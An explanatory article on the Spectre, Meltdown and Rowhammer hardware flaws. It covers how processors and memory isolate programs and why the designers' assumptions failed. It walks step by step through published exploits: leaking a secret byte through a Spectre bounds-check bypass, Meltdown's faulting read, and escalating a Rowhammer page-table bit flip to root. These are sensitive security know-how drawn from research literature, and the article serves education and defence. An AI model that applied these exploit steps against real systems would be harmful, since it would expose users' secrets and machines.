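# Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer: security flaws hidden in trusted hardware designs, and what they suggest about AI systems believed safe

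## How computers keep programs apart, and what designers assumed

Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer are security flaws in the hardware of ordinary computers. Spectre and Meltdown are in the processor and let a program read data, such as passwords, that belong to other programs or to the operating system. Rowhammer is in the memory chips and lets a program change data without permission. All three can work even when the software has no mistakes, and all were found in products that had passed their makers' tests. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of devices with vulnerable types of processor in the billions. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports Rowhammer errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. A similar worry applies to AI systems, which also come into wide use on the basis of tests for the kinds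 of failure somebody has already thought of.

### Programs that do not trust each other

A laptop often runs a mail program, a word processor and a browser at the same time, and the browser runs code from every site its user opens. In a data centre, one machine may serve several customers who know nothing of each other. Any program could be hostile to the others, so the computer has to keep each program's memory separate. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, call this separation a cornerstone of computing. It depends on both the processor and the operating system.

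The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that manages memory, devices and all other programs. It has powers that ordinary programs lack, because the processor runs code at different privilege levels. Intel's and AMD's x86 processors have four, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. According to *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*, these levels restrict access to memory, the ports to outside devices and certain machine instructions. In practice the kernel runs at level 0 and applications at level 3. An application that needs a service, such as reading a file, makes a system call. The processor then raises the privilege level and jumps into the kernel, but only to an entry point that the kernel has set in advance. The entry point is fixed because, according to Harvard University's course notes *Kernel 2*, a program that could jump to any address in privileged code might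 pick one that lets it escape its limits, such as a spot just past a permission check.

Memory needs finer control than four levels can give. Each running program, or process, has its own private set of memory addresses, called virtual addresses. The processor translates each virtual address into a physical address, the actual location in the memory chips. It does this in blocks called pages, usually 4,096 bytes each, using a page table that the kernel keeps for each process.

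Suppose a program reads virtual address 10,000. That address lies in page 2 (counting from 0), 1,808 bytes from the start of the page. The processor looks up entry 2 of the page table, which holds a physical page number, say 7, and a few permission bits. If the bits allow the read, the processor fetches the byte 1,808 places into physical page 7, at physical address 30,480. If they don't, it raises a fault, and the kernel either repairs the table or ends the program. Another process can use virtual address 10,000 at the same moment and reach a different byte, because it has a different page table.

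The operating system writes the page table, and the hardware consults it on every memory access (University of San Francisco, 2026). According to course notes from the University of Virginia, the hardware must guarantee that only the kernel can change a page table and that every memory access goes through one. With both guarantees in place, a program cannot even refer to memory that its own page table leaves out.

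Until 2018 the major operating systems also mapped the kernel's memory in every process's page table and relied on a supervisor bit to keep ordinary programs out of those pages. Lipp and colleagues explain that this saved time because the processor did not have to change tables each time a program called the kernel. On Linux and OS X the kernel's part of the table covered all of the machine's physical memory, and on Windows it covered a large part, so a single permission check protected nearly all of the computer's memory from ordinary programs.

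### What the manual promises, and how the chip delivers it

Programmers write for a processor's architecture, the behaviour that the manufacturer promises in the manual. This behaviour covers what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, the few slots that hold the values the processor is working on. Intel's manual for its main line of processors runs to ten volumes (Intel, 2023). The microarchitecture is the internal machinery, such as caches and predictors, that delivers the promised behaviour quickly. Manufacturers can redesign it from one generation to the next, and old programs still work as long as the architecture stays the same.

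A computer's architecture specifies what its operations do, but not how long they take. Hill (2019), in *Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre*, defined architecture as "the timing-independent functional behavior of a computer". By this definition, a chip is equally correct whether it takes 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) or 100 to load a number. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who won the Turing Award for their work on processor design, made the same point in a 2018 lecture at ISCA, the field's main conference, and added that nobody had so far asked architects for much security beyond page-level protection and support for virtual machines.

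Most of the machinery exists because main memory is slow. A read from main memory takes 50 to 100 nanoseconds, or 150 to 300 clock cycles on a 3 GHz processor (Cafiero, 2026, *Memory hierarchy*). Processors therefore keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast stores on the chip itself. A read that finds its data in a cache, called a cache hit, takes about 1 nanosecond in the closest cache, 3 to 5 in the next and 10 to 15 in the third. If the read misses in all three, the processor fetches the data from main memory and leaves a copy in the cache for next time. Arm's *About memory latency* reproduces a well-known list with slightly different figures, 0.5 nanoseconds for the closest cache and 100 for main memory. By these two sets of figures, a read from main memory takes 50 to 200 times as long as one from the closest cache.

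The average access time follows from a short formula in Cafiero's notes:

average time = hit time + (miss rate × miss penalty)

With a single cache, a hit time of 1 nanosecond, a miss penalty of 100 nanoseconds and a miss rate of 2%, the average read takes 3 nanoseconds. A fairly small cache therefore avoids almost all of the delay. But programs share caches. On typical Intel chips, each core (one of several processors on the same chip) has its own first two caches and all the cores share the third, so data that one program loads can push out another program's data.

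Caches shorten the wait for memory but don't eliminate it, so processors also do other work while they wait. If a program's fifth instruction needs a number from main memory and the sixth doesn't depend on it, a processor with out-of-order execution runs the sixth first. It holds finished instructions in a queue called the reorder buffer and retires them in program order, which makes their results permanent. If the fifth instruction causes a fault, the processor discards the sixth's result and leaves the architectural state as if the sixth had never run.

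Often the next instruction depends on the missing data. A program may contain a branch of the form "if x is less than 10, do A, otherwise do B", when x will not arrive for several hundred cycles. The processor then saves a checkpoint of its registers, predicts one of the two paths and starts on it. If the prediction turns out to be right, the processor keeps the results and has saved the time it would have spent waiting. If it was wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and takes the other path. Running instructions before it is certain that the program needs them, and discarding the results if it does not, is called speculative execution. (Lipp and colleagues use the term only for instructions that follow a branch. The wider sense also covers the sixth instruction above, which ran before the processor had detected the fault in the fifth.) A wrong prediction loses little time. Kocher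 and colleagues describe the resulting performance as comparable to idling, and Arm's list gives 5 nanoseconds for a mispredicted branch, a twentieth of the time for a trip to main memory.

The gain still depends on good predictions. A branch predictor is the part of the processor that predicts where a program will go next from where it went before. A simple version for a yes-or-no branch is a counter from 0 to 3. It goes up each time the program takes the branch and down each time it does not, and it predicts "taken" at 2 or 3. If a branch repeats a loop a hundred times and then leaves it, a settled counter is wrong only at the end, and it still predicts "taken" when the loop next starts. Modern predictors also record the last several outcomes, so they can pick up recurring patterns. For a branch that can lead to many places, a branch target buffer stores the address it last led to. All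 these records come from whatever has recently run on the core, so one program's behaviour can affect another program, as Kocher and colleagues point out.

All of this changes how long a computation takes but not its result, and other programs can measure that time. A side channel is an unintended way to learn data from timing or other physical effects of a computation. Long before Spectre, researchers had extracted cryptographic keys from power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sound, but those methods need equipment near the machine, while a cache attack needs only a clock. If a read takes 1 nanosecond, something used that data recently, and if it takes 100, probably nothing did.

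### Memory cells, rows and refresh

Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. A DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor acts as the capacitor's gate. The cells form a grid. A wire along each row, called the wordline, opens all the gates in that row at once, and a wire down each column, called the bitline, carries the charge out.

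Kim and colleagues describe a memory access in three steps. First, the memory controller, a circuit usually located in the processor, opens, or "activates", a row by raising the voltage on its wordline. The row's cells drain their charge into a row buffer, which immediately writes it back. Second, the controller reads or writes the relevant columns in the buffer. Third, it lowers the voltage to close the row. It must do this before opening another row in the same bank, the group of rows that share a buffer. Repeated reads of an open row do not activate it again, so a row is activated many times only if the controller keeps switching between it and other rows in its bank.

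Kim and colleagues give the example of a 2-gigabyte memory with eight banks, each with 32,768 rows of 8 kilobytes. Each row can hold two ordinary pages, so neighbouring rows can hold pages that belong to different programs. The page table does not record which rows are neighbours.

Charge leaks out of the capacitors, so a cell soon loses its bit unless the controller refreshes it, which means restoring it to full charge. The standard for DDR3, the type of memory Kim and colleagues studied, guarantees that a cell keeps its data for at least 64 milliseconds, and the controller has to refresh every row within that period. It does this with 8,192 refresh commands, one every 7.8 microseconds, each of which covers several rows. Electrically, refreshing a row and activating it are the same operation. Activations of the same row must be at least about 50 nanoseconds apart, so a program can activate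 a row at most about 1.28 million times between refreshes (64 milliseconds divided by 50 nanoseconds). Page tables control which pages a program may use, but they don't limit how often it uses them.

### The two assumptions

The protection that page tables give depends on the hardware underneath them, and designers took two things about that hardware for granted.

Designers assumed that discarded work leaves nothing an attacker can read. Kocher and colleagues wrote that people had supposed wrong predictions had no consequences for security because processors restore their registers afterwards. Paul Turner, a Google engineer, recalled the old view of a discarded speculation in a talk reported by The Next Platform: "It can't be observed and there are no side effects." But processors restore only the state that the architecture describes, and caches keep what the discarded instructions loaded.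 Daniel Moghimi, a security researcher at Google, wrote in Computer Architecture Today that many of the buffers inside a processor core date from a time when people saw no need to clear them often. The architecture manual doesn't require it either. In conference slides for *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) went through the parts of the processor that Spectre uses and found that each complied with the architecture's specification.

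Designers also assumed that accessing one memory address does not alter the data at another. Kim and colleagues split this into two rules, that a read should not change data at any address and that a write should change only the data at the address it targets. A processor that leaks data through its cache still computes every result correctly, but a memory chip has malfunctioned according to its documentation if a bit changes in a row that nobody wrote to. The permission check does not prevent this, because the program responsible has accessed only its own pages.

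Three security terms help describe such failures. A threat model specifies which attackers, with which abilities, a defence should withstand. Page tables withstand a hostile program that requests forbidden addresses, but processor designers' threat model largely left out a hostile program that times its own permitted reads. A mitigation makes an attack harder or blocks it without necessarily removing its cause. For instance, refreshing memory more often leaves less time to disturb a row, but the cells stay just as sensitive. A flaw class is a family of weaknesses that share one cause, so fixing one leaves the others open. Sixteen months after the disclosure of Spectre, Kocher and colleagues were already calling it a "messy class of vulnerabilities" in their slides, and they listed NetSpectre, Foreshadow, SpectreRSB and several other related results.

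The main dates are these:

- Mid-1990s: processors with speculative execution reach personal computers and small servers. An early example is the Pentium Pro, for which Intel's *Pentium Pro Family Developer's Manual* (1996) appeared in January 1996.
- 2014: Kim and colleagues publish their paper on Rowhammer.
- January 2018: researchers disclose Spectre and Meltdown. *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018), a blog post of 12 January, places the news in the week before.

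## How Spectre and Meltdown read secret data

Spectre and Meltdown both work in two stages. First the attacker gets the processor to use a secret in instructions whose results it will later discard. Then the attacker works out the secret from what those instructions left in the cache. Kocher and colleagues call the discarded instructions transient, and a transient execution attack is one that recovers data from their traces. The two flaws differ only in the first stage, where Spectre depends on a wrong prediction and Meltdown on a permission check that takes effect too late.

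### Reading the cache with a clock

Caches store memory in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long. When a program reads one byte, the processor loads the whole line that contains it. Both original papers used Flush+Reload, a method in which the attacker and the victim share some memory, such as the code of a common library. The attacker removes a shared line from the cache with a dedicated x86 instruction, lets the victim run, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime. JavaScript has no instruction for removing lines, so in their browser attack Kocher and colleagues pushed them out of the cache by reading about 2,000 other addresses.

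Timing one cache line shows only whether that line was loaded. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker sets aside 256 lines, one for each value, and has the transient instructions load the line whose number equals the secret byte. Lipp and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless program that caused a fault and then, in an instruction it should never have reached, read page 84 of a 256-page array. When they timed reads from all 256 pages afterwards, only page 84 was fast. They put each line on its own page because the processor often loads nearby lines automatically, but not across a page boundary.

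### Spectre variant 1: reading past a bounds check

Programs often receive a number from outside and use it to pick an item from a list, or array. A careful programmer first checks that the number is within the array. The example in Kocher and colleagues is a piece of victim code of this kind:

    if (x < array1_size)
        y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];

The code might belong to the kernel or to a cryptographic library, and x comes from somebody the victim doesn't trust. If x is smaller than the length of array1, the code reads item x, multiplies it by 4,096 and uses the result as a position in a second array. If x is too large, the code does nothing, so it is safe by the rules of the architecture.

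Suppose array1 has 16 one-byte items and starts at address 1,000. The victim keeps a secret at address 5,000, and the secret's first byte is the letter S, which computers store as the number 83. If array1 were long enough, its item 4,000 would be at address 5,000.

1. The attacker calls the code several times with values of x between 0 and 15. The check passes every time, and the branch predictor comes to predict that it will pass.
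2. The attacker removes the length of array1 from the cache, along with the 256 lines of array2 that matter. The secret itself should be in the cache, as it will be if the victim has used it recently.
3. The attacker calls the code with x = 4,000. The processor can't do the comparison until the length arrives from main memory. The predictor indicates that the check will pass, so the processor carries on, reads address 5,000 and has the number 83 almost at once.
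4. Still ahead of the check, the processor multiplies 83 by 4,096 and requests the byte at position 339,968 of array2. That request starts loading one particular line into the cache.
5. The length arrives. It is 16, so the prediction was wrong, and the processor restores its registers. As far as the victim program can tell, nothing happened, but the line stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 candidate lines. Number 83 is fast and the other 255 are slow, so the secret byte is 83.

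To get the next byte, the attacker repeats the procedure with x = 4,001.

The attacker doesn't need access to array2. In a version Kocher and colleagues describe, the attacker calls the same code again with a permitted index and times the whole call. If the item at that index equals the secret, the array2 line the call needs is already in the cache and the call tends to finish sooner, so each call tests one guess. The two reads can also come well after the check. On an Intel Core i7-4650U, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions in between.

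The attack needs victim code that contains a suitable pattern. Horn (2018), writing for Google's security team Project Zero, reported that he had not found an exploitable example in existing software. He and his colleagues instead used eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that accepts small programs from ordinary users, for instance to filter network traffic. The kernel inspects each program and then runs it with its own privileges, so an attacker could submit a program containing the vulnerable pattern and have the kernel run it.

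Browsers are vulnerable to a similar attack because they translate a website's JavaScript into machine code and add the bounds checks themselves. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome gave scripts a deliberately imprecise clock to hinder timing attacks, so the researchers built a more precise one using a second thread that counted continuously.

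### Spectre variant 2: choosing where the victim jumps

Variant 2 can make the victim program jump almost anywhere in its own code, whereas Variant 1 can only send it down one of two paths that its programmer wrote.

Spectre's second variant exploits indirect jumps, whose destination the program looks up while running. For example, a program that opens several kinds of file may store the address of the right routine in memory and jump to whatever address it finds there. If that address is not in the cache, the processor gets a predicted destination from the branch target buffer and starts running code there.

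The attacker can train this prediction from a separate process, because the predictor identifies jumps by only part of their addresses. On the Intel Haswell processor that Horn studied, the basic predictor used the lowest 31 bits of a jump's address and combined some of those, so it treated certain different jumps as the same. The attacker's process repeatedly jumps to the virtual address at which the victim holds some useful code. Kocher and colleagues found that the contents of that address in the attacker's process do not matter. The predictor even recorded jumps to addresses that the attacker was not allowed to execute, if the attacker's program handled the resulting fault. When the victim later reaches its own indirect jump, the processor briefly runs the code at the address the attacker trained.

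That code has to be in the victim's memory already, so the attacker looks for a gadget, a short run of existing instructions that will leak data if the processor executes it at the wrong moment. A gadget can be as short as two instructions. The first reads memory at an address that the attacker controls and adds the value to a register, and the second reads memory at the address now in that register. The second read leaves the same kind of trace as the read from array2 in variant 1. Attackers often have some control over the registers, since functions that process outside data tend to leave that data in registers when they call other functions. Even a very simple Windows program has several megabytes of shared library code in its memory to search for gadgets, and Kocher and colleagues found usable ones there for their demonstration.

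Much of the work on variant 2 was discovering how the predictor behaved, because Intel had not documented it in enough detail. Horn's first attempts succeeded less than 1% of the time. He and his colleagues then worked out that Haswell has a second predictor for indirect calls, which also uses a compressed record of the last 29 branches taken. In a test program that controlled for this history, the success rate rose above 99%.

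Researchers used the method against KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. They read the host kernel's memory from inside a virtual machine, although data centres rely on that kernel to keep customers apart. They used the host's eBPF interpreter as a gadget. A virtual machine has no legitimate way to call this routine, but the attack only required it to be present in the host's memory.

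### Meltdown: using data before the fault arrives

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads an address that belongs to the kernel, so the attacker doesn't need to train a predictor or rely on the victim's code.

Before 2018, only the supervisor bit stopped a program from reading kernel memory. An affected processor looks up the page-table entry and starts fetching the data while it checks the permission. If the check fails, the processor records a fault but does not act on it until the instruction retires, which earlier instructions may delay. In the meantime, the processor passes the data to the instructions that follow. Horn suggested that processors likely work this way because making every read wait for its permission check could slow them considerably.

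Lipp and colleagues describe Meltdown in three steps. First, the attacker's program loads a forbidden byte into a register. Second, the next instructions multiply the byte by 4,096 and read that position in the attacker's array, which loads one of 256 lines into the cache. The fault then takes effect and the processor discards the results of these instructions, but the line stays in the cache. Third, the attacker times a read of each line, and the number of the fastest one is again the secret byte.

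A fault normally ends the program, so the attacker has to keep the program running after the fault or avoid the fault. The attacker can make the forbidden read in a second process and let that process crash, or register a routine that handles the fault. A third option is TSX, an Intel feature that groups several memory operations and cancels them all if one fails, without raising a fault. TSX was faster than handling faults, and Lipp and colleagues used it for their speed measurements.

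Meltdown depends on a race between the fault and the instructions that carry the secret into the cache. If the fault takes effect first, the attacker usually sees a zero. On an Intel Core i5-6200U, an unoptimised version of the attack read a zero 5.25% of the time, and retrying reduced that to 0.67%.

A successful attacker could read far more than the kernel's own data, because Linux mapped all physical memory in the kernel's part of the page table. Linux could place this map at a random position, but only within a range of 2^40 bytes, so on a machine with 8 gigabytes (2^33 bytes) of memory the attacker had to try at most 2^40 / 2^33 = 128 places. Lipp and colleagues also broke the separation between containers, a lightweight alternative to virtual machines in which several customers share one kernel. From one container, they read the memory of another that they had set up themselves.

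### Which machines leaked, and how fast

Kocher and colleagues found Spectre in every processor they tested that uses speculative execution. These included five generations of Intel chips, from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake, AMD's Ryzen, and several Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. Horn tested an Intel Haswell Xeon, an AMD FX, an AMD PRO and the Arm Cortex-A57 in a Nexus 5X phone. All four showed the basic effect of variant 1 within a single process. Horn could read kernel memory on the Intel chip under ordinary settings, but on the AMD PRO only with an optional eBPF compiler switched on.

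Meltdown affected fewer processor designs than Spectre. Lipp and colleagues reproduced it on eleven Intel processors, two of them in rented cloud servers, and on the Samsung-designed cores of a Galaxy S7 phone. The attack failed on the Arm-designed cores of the same phone and on the AMD processors they tried.

The first rate in the table comes from Kocher and colleagues, the two rates for reading a Linux kernel through Spectre come from Horn, and the Meltdown rates come from Lipp and colleagues.

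| Attack | Processor | Memory the attacker read | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | Intel Core i7-4650U | Same process | about 10 KB/s |
| Spectre variant 1 | Intel Xeon E5-1650 v3 | Linux kernel | about 2 KB/s |
| Spectre variant 2 | Intel Xeon E5-1650 v3 | Host's Linux kernel, from a virtual machine | about 1.5 KB/s |
| Meltdown | Intel Core i7-8700K | Kernel data in the closest cache | up to 582 KB/s |
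| Meltdown | Intel Core i7-6700K | Kernel data in the third cache | about 12 KB/s |
| Meltdown | Various | Kernel data in main memory only | under 0.01 KB/s on most machines, 3.2 KB/s with optimisations |

The highest Meltdown rate applies only to data that the processor has just used. Most of a computer's memory is not in any cache at a given moment, and copying 8 gigabytes at 3.2 KB/s would take about 29 days. But an attacker seldom needs all of it, and reading a 32-byte encryption key at that rate takes a hundredth of a second once the attacker knows where it is. Accuracy also varied. One Xeon processor leaked 491 KB/s with at least a tenth of the bytes wrong, while a slower version of the attack ran at 137 KB/s without errors.

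The table does not include the setup time for Spectre attacks. Horn's variant 1 attack took about 4 seconds to start. His variant 2 attack took 10 to 30 minutes on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, mostly to locate things in the host. It was also written for one version of the host's kernel. Meltdown was therefore the more immediate danger in early 2018, even though Spectre affected more kinds of processor.

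### Why Meltdown has a hardware cure and Spectre is harder

In a Meltdown attack, the processor lets a program compute with data that the program has no right to read. Designers could prevent this by making each read wait for its permission check, but Lipp and colleagues expected that to slow every memory access considerably. Another fix, which slows the processor less, is to let it continue but give the later instructions a dummy value, such as zero, instead of the forbidden data. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, report that AMD's processors already did this for kernel pages and that Intel had adopted it in its Whiskey Lake chips. When they switched off Linux's software protection on a Whiskey Lake machine, the original Meltdown attack no longer worked.

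Executing instructions after a forbidden access does not by itself leak secret data. Lipp and colleagues' harmless page test worked reliably even on the AMD and Arm chips that resisted Meltdown, so these chips did execute instructions after a fault, but without exposing the secret.

Whether Meltdown counts as an error depends on the standard. Lipp and colleagues considered it legitimate under the architecture to let the forbidden read go ahead, since its result never reaches a register or memory location that the program can see. Intel likewise stated that the attacks did not mean a processor was "working outside its intended functional specification". But affected processors did not apply the supervisor bit to transient instructions, which was at least a failure of isolation, and designers could repair it at a specific place in the chip.

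Spectre has no such place. In the worked example, the victim's code reads the victim's own secret at address 5,000, which the page table allows. The program sets the limit on x, and the processor has no separate record of where array1 ends. The processor predicted that the check would pass because it had passed on every earlier call, so the prediction was not a malfunction either. Arm described the speculation functionality as "working as intended" in its statement on the flaws. Kocher and colleagues attribute Spectre to the combination of several widely used features, not to a mistake in any one of them. They point out that a processor that fully protects kernel memory from transient instructions is still vulnerable to Spectre.

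Turning off speculative execution would stop Spectre but make processors much slower. Keeping transient instructions from changing the cache would not be enough, because the cache is only the most convenient place to find their traces. For example, the time a transient multiplication takes may depend on the numbers being multiplied. A later multiplication that needs the same circuit may have to wait, and an attacker can learn something about the numbers by measuring the delay. Kocher and colleagues concluded that almost any observable effect of transient instructions could leak data.

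The difficulty of finding usable victim code gave some protection against Spectre. Canella and colleagues counted only four academic papers that had exploited Spectre in real-world software, and most of the attacks they listed relied on a compiler, such as those for JavaScript or eBPF, that attackers could use to generate the vulnerable code. By contrast, researchers already had convincing Meltdown attacks that could copy the memory of any process.

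### Sorting the attacks by cause

New variants appeared throughout 2018, and their names gave little idea of how they were related. Canella and colleagues arranged them in a tree according to what makes the processor run instructions that it later discards. Attacks that rely on a wrong prediction belong to the Spectre branch, and those that rely on a fault belong to the Meltdown branch. They then divided the Spectre branch by predictor and the Meltdown branch by type of fault. How the attacker recovers the data doesn't affect an attack's place in the tree, because the recovery methods are interchangeable.

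| Name in the tree | Cause of the discarded work | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT | Wrong prediction of a yes-or-no branch | Spectre variant 1 |
| Spectre-BTB | Wrong prediction of a jump's destination | Spectre variant 2 |
| Spectre-RSB | Wrong prediction of where a function returns to | ret2spec |
| Spectre-STL | Wrong prediction that a read does not depend on an earlier write | Spectre variant 4 |
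| Meltdown-US | Access to a page reserved for the kernel | Meltdown |
| Meltdown-P | Access to a page marked as absent | Foreshadow |
| Meltdown-RW | Write to a read-only page | Spectre variant 1.2 |
| Meltdown-PK | Access to a page that the program has locked with a protection key | none (new) |
| Meltdown-GP | Read of a privileged system register | Variant 3a |
| Meltdown-NM | Use of a floating-point unit marked as unavailable | Lazy FP |
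| Meltdown-BR | Array index that fails a hardware bounds check | none (new) |

The scheme groups "Spectre variant 1.2" with Meltdown, despite its name, because the attack involves no prediction. Defences against Spectre would therefore not address its cause.

It also showed which combinations nobody had tried. Canella and colleagues tested them and found six new attacks, two of the Meltdown type and four of the Spectre type. One of them, Meltdown-BR, worked on AMD processors, which contradicted AMD's claim to be immune to this type of flaw. The four Spectre attacks used new ways of training a predictor. An attacker has four methods of training, because they can use either the victim's own branch or a different branch whose address looks the same to the predictor, and can do so from inside the victim's process or from another one. Earlier attacks on yes-or-no branches had used only the victim's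 own branch inside the victim's process. All four methods worked on the Intel, AMD and Arm processors in the study, so an attacker could prepare a Spectre variant 1 attack without first running the victim's code.

Other combinations turned out to be safe. After a division by zero, for example, the Intel and AMD chips continued with a result of zero, so there was no data to leak. The tree was still a useful guide to where to look, as the Whiskey Lake results show. That chip had a hardware fix for the original Meltdown but still leaked through Meltdown-RW and Meltdown-BR. These two attacks let a program bypass limits within its own privilege level. They do not expose the kernel, but they have the same cause as Meltdown.

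### Foreshadow and data sampling

Foreshadow was the most serious early addition to the Meltdown family of attacks. Its first target was SGX, an Intel feature that creates protected areas of memory, called enclaves, that even the kernel cannot read. Plain Meltdown fails against an enclave because a forbidden read returns a dummy value and causes no fault. A Foreshadow attacker causes a fault by marking the enclave's page as absent in the page table.

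When the processor finds such an entry, it stops translating the address. But to save time, it has already started searching its closest cache, the L1 cache, using the physical address still written in the entry. If the L1 cache holds data from that address, the processor passes the data to the transient instructions, regardless of who owns the data. Intel named this flaw L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF.

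The same flaw affects ordinary systems. When a kernel moves a page to disk, it marks the entry as absent and may use the remaining bits to record the page's location on disk. If those bits also form a valid physical address, a program can read any data from that address that is in the L1 cache. The risk is greater with virtual machines, because the software inside one writes its own page tables and can enter any physical address. According to Canella and colleagues, a hostile virtual machine could read the host's entire L1 cache this way, including data from other virtual machines.

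Microarchitectural data sampling can leak data that doesn't come from the address in the attacker's instruction. The original Meltdown paper contains an early hint of this. Lipp and colleagues marked some pages so the processor would never cache them, and found that they could still read them if the victim had just used the data on the same core. They suspected the line fill buffers, small internal stores that hold data on its way into the core, and left the question for later work. In a data sampling attack, the attacker makes a read that faults or that the processor has to repeat, and the processor briefly supplies leftover data from one of these buffers. The attacker can't choose an address, so they repeatedly collect whatever passes through until they find something useful.

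The references in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) date two such attacks, ZombieLoad and Fallout, to 2019. *μRL* (2025) describes a third, RIDL, as leaking data between processes and across privilege levels. Fallout works on newer processors whose hardware changes were supposed to make them immune to Meltdown. Canella and colleagues' 2018 tree does not include these attacks, but by its rule they belong mostly on the Meltdown branch, since they usually start from a faulting read rather than a wrong prediction. The hardware fix for Meltdown blocked leaks from kernel pages but not from the buffers.

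The distinction between Spectre and Meltdown attacks has since become less clear. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) describes an attack called μSpectre. Microcode is the set of small built-in programs that a processor uses to carry out its more complicated instructions. These programs contain branches, and the processor predicts those too. μSpectre exploits wrong predictions at this level, which is invisible to software, and it can look like a Meltdown attack from outside. Researchers have to know what happened inside the chip to classify an attack correctly, and manufacturers publish little about that. A defender who mistakes μSpectre for Meltdown would look for a faulty permission check when the cause is a wrong prediction.

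## How Rowhammer changes memory it does not access

In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly opens a memory row that holds its own data (the aggressor row) until a bit changes in a nearby row (the victim row). Unlike Spectre and Meltdown, Rowhammer doesn't depend on speculative execution.

### The race against refresh

Each time the memory controller opens or closes a row, the change in the wordline's voltage slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows, and some of them leak charge faster than usual. Normally a refresh restores the charge before the bit changes. But a refresh reads each cell and writes back the result, so if a cell has leaked so much that its 1 reads as a 0, the refresh writes back a 0 and the original bit is lost.

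The attacker therefore has to do the damage within one refresh period of 64 milliseconds, which has room for about 1.28 million activations of a row at 50 nanoseconds each. The smallest number of activations that flips a bit in a nearby row within that period is the hammer threshold. The lowest that Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 was 139,000, which takes

139,000 × 50 ns = 6.95 ms

or about a ninth of the refresh period. An attacker could waste almost nine-tenths of the available activations and still flip a bit.

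Ordinary programs seldom open one row so often, because they get most of their data from a cache. Kim and colleagues wrote a short loop that avoids the cache. It reads address X, reads address Y, removes both from the cache with the instruction that Flush+Reload also uses, and starts again. X and Y are in different rows of the same bank, so the controller has to close one row to open the other. The loop needs no special privileges. With a 2-gigabyte module, it flipped between 16,000 and 23,000 bits on each of three generations of Intel processor, and 59 on an AMD processor that accessed memory about half as fast. When they changed the loop to read only X, no bits flipped, because the row stayed open.

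### The 2014 survey

To find out how common the problem was, Kim and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers, containing 972 chips in total. They kept the modules at about 50 °C and connected them to programmable circuit boards instead of a normal memory controller, so they could choose every command and its timing. They filled alternate rows with 0s and 1s, opened each row every 55 nanoseconds for two refresh periods, and then checked the whole module for changes. They repeated the test with the 0s and 1s swapped.

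Bits flipped in 110 of the 129 modules. The oldest of these dated from the 26th week of 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Of the 19 without errors, 18 dated from 2011 or earlier. Some vulnerable modules had only a few weak cells, while the worst had about 10 million, or one cell in 1,700. Errors began to appear in each manufacturer's modules at a fairly clear date, which coincided with a new version of its chips. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the manufacturer had moved to a more advanced production process.

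The result of 110 out of 129 modules rules out a single bad batch or a single careless manufacturer as the cause. It is not an estimate of how many computers were at risk, because the sample contained large groups of identical modules, and 18 modules from one manufacturer were engineering samples.

The threshold of 139,000 comes from a much smaller test. Kim and colleagues picked three modules with many errors, one from each manufacturer, and measured the threshold only in the first bank of each. The other two modules had thresholds of 155,000 and 284,000, and some of the modules they didn't measure may have had thresholds below 139,000.

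They also ran the full test ten times on these three modules. About three-quarters of the cells that ever flipped did so every time, so an attacker who finds a weak cell can usually flip it again. Surprisingly, few of the vulnerable cells were among those that leak fastest on their own. The researchers left each module without refresh for 10 seconds to identify about a million of its leakiest cells. At most 700 of these were also vulnerable to Rowhammer, so a factory test for leaky cells would have missed nearly all the vulnerable ones.

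### From one flipped bit to all of memory

Kim and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to take over a computer this way but left the attempt to others. Seaborn and Dullien succeeded in 2015 and described their method in *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, a post for Google's Project Zero.

They attacked the page table. On the machines they used, each entry is 64 bits long. If one bit of an entry's physical page number flips, the entry points to a different page, and the processor gives the program access to that page instead. Suppose one of the attacker's entries points to physical page 1,000 and the lowest bit of that number flips from 0 to 1. The entry now points to page 1,001. If that page contains one of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write new entries into it and reach any page in the machine's memory.

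A random flip would rarely be this useful, so the attack prepares memory to make it likely:

1. The program takes a large block of memory and hammers random pairs of addresses in it until a bit flips. On a machine with 16 banks, one pair in 16 is in the same bank, which is often enough.
2. It checks where in a 64-bit entry the flipped bit would fall. A flip in the top bit of the page number would point past the end of physical memory, so the program ignores it and keeps looking. A flip in the lowest bit always leads to a real page.
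3. It maps the same file into its address space again and again, up to about 65,000 times. Each mapping makes the kernel create another page table, and eventually these tables fill most of physical memory. Filling 3 gigabytes took about 3 seconds.
4. Partway through, it gives the page with the weak cell back to the kernel but keeps the aggressor rows. The kernel will probably use that page for one of the new tables.
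5. It hammers the same rows again. If the cell flips as before, an entry in that table now points to a different physical page. Most of memory consists of the attacker's page tables, so the new page is probably one of them.
6. It looks through its mappings for a page that no longer shows the contents of the file. If that page is a page table, the program can now write to it.

Seaborn and Dullien used this access to overwrite part of ping, a standard network tool that runs with administrator rights on Linux. When they started ping, it ran their code with full control of the computer.

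Their other attack targeted Native Client, a system that inspected untrusted machine code and ran it only if every instruction was safe. A bit flip after the inspection could make a safe instruction unsafe. The program could read its own code, so it hammered memory until it found a flip it could use. About 13% of the possible flips were usable.

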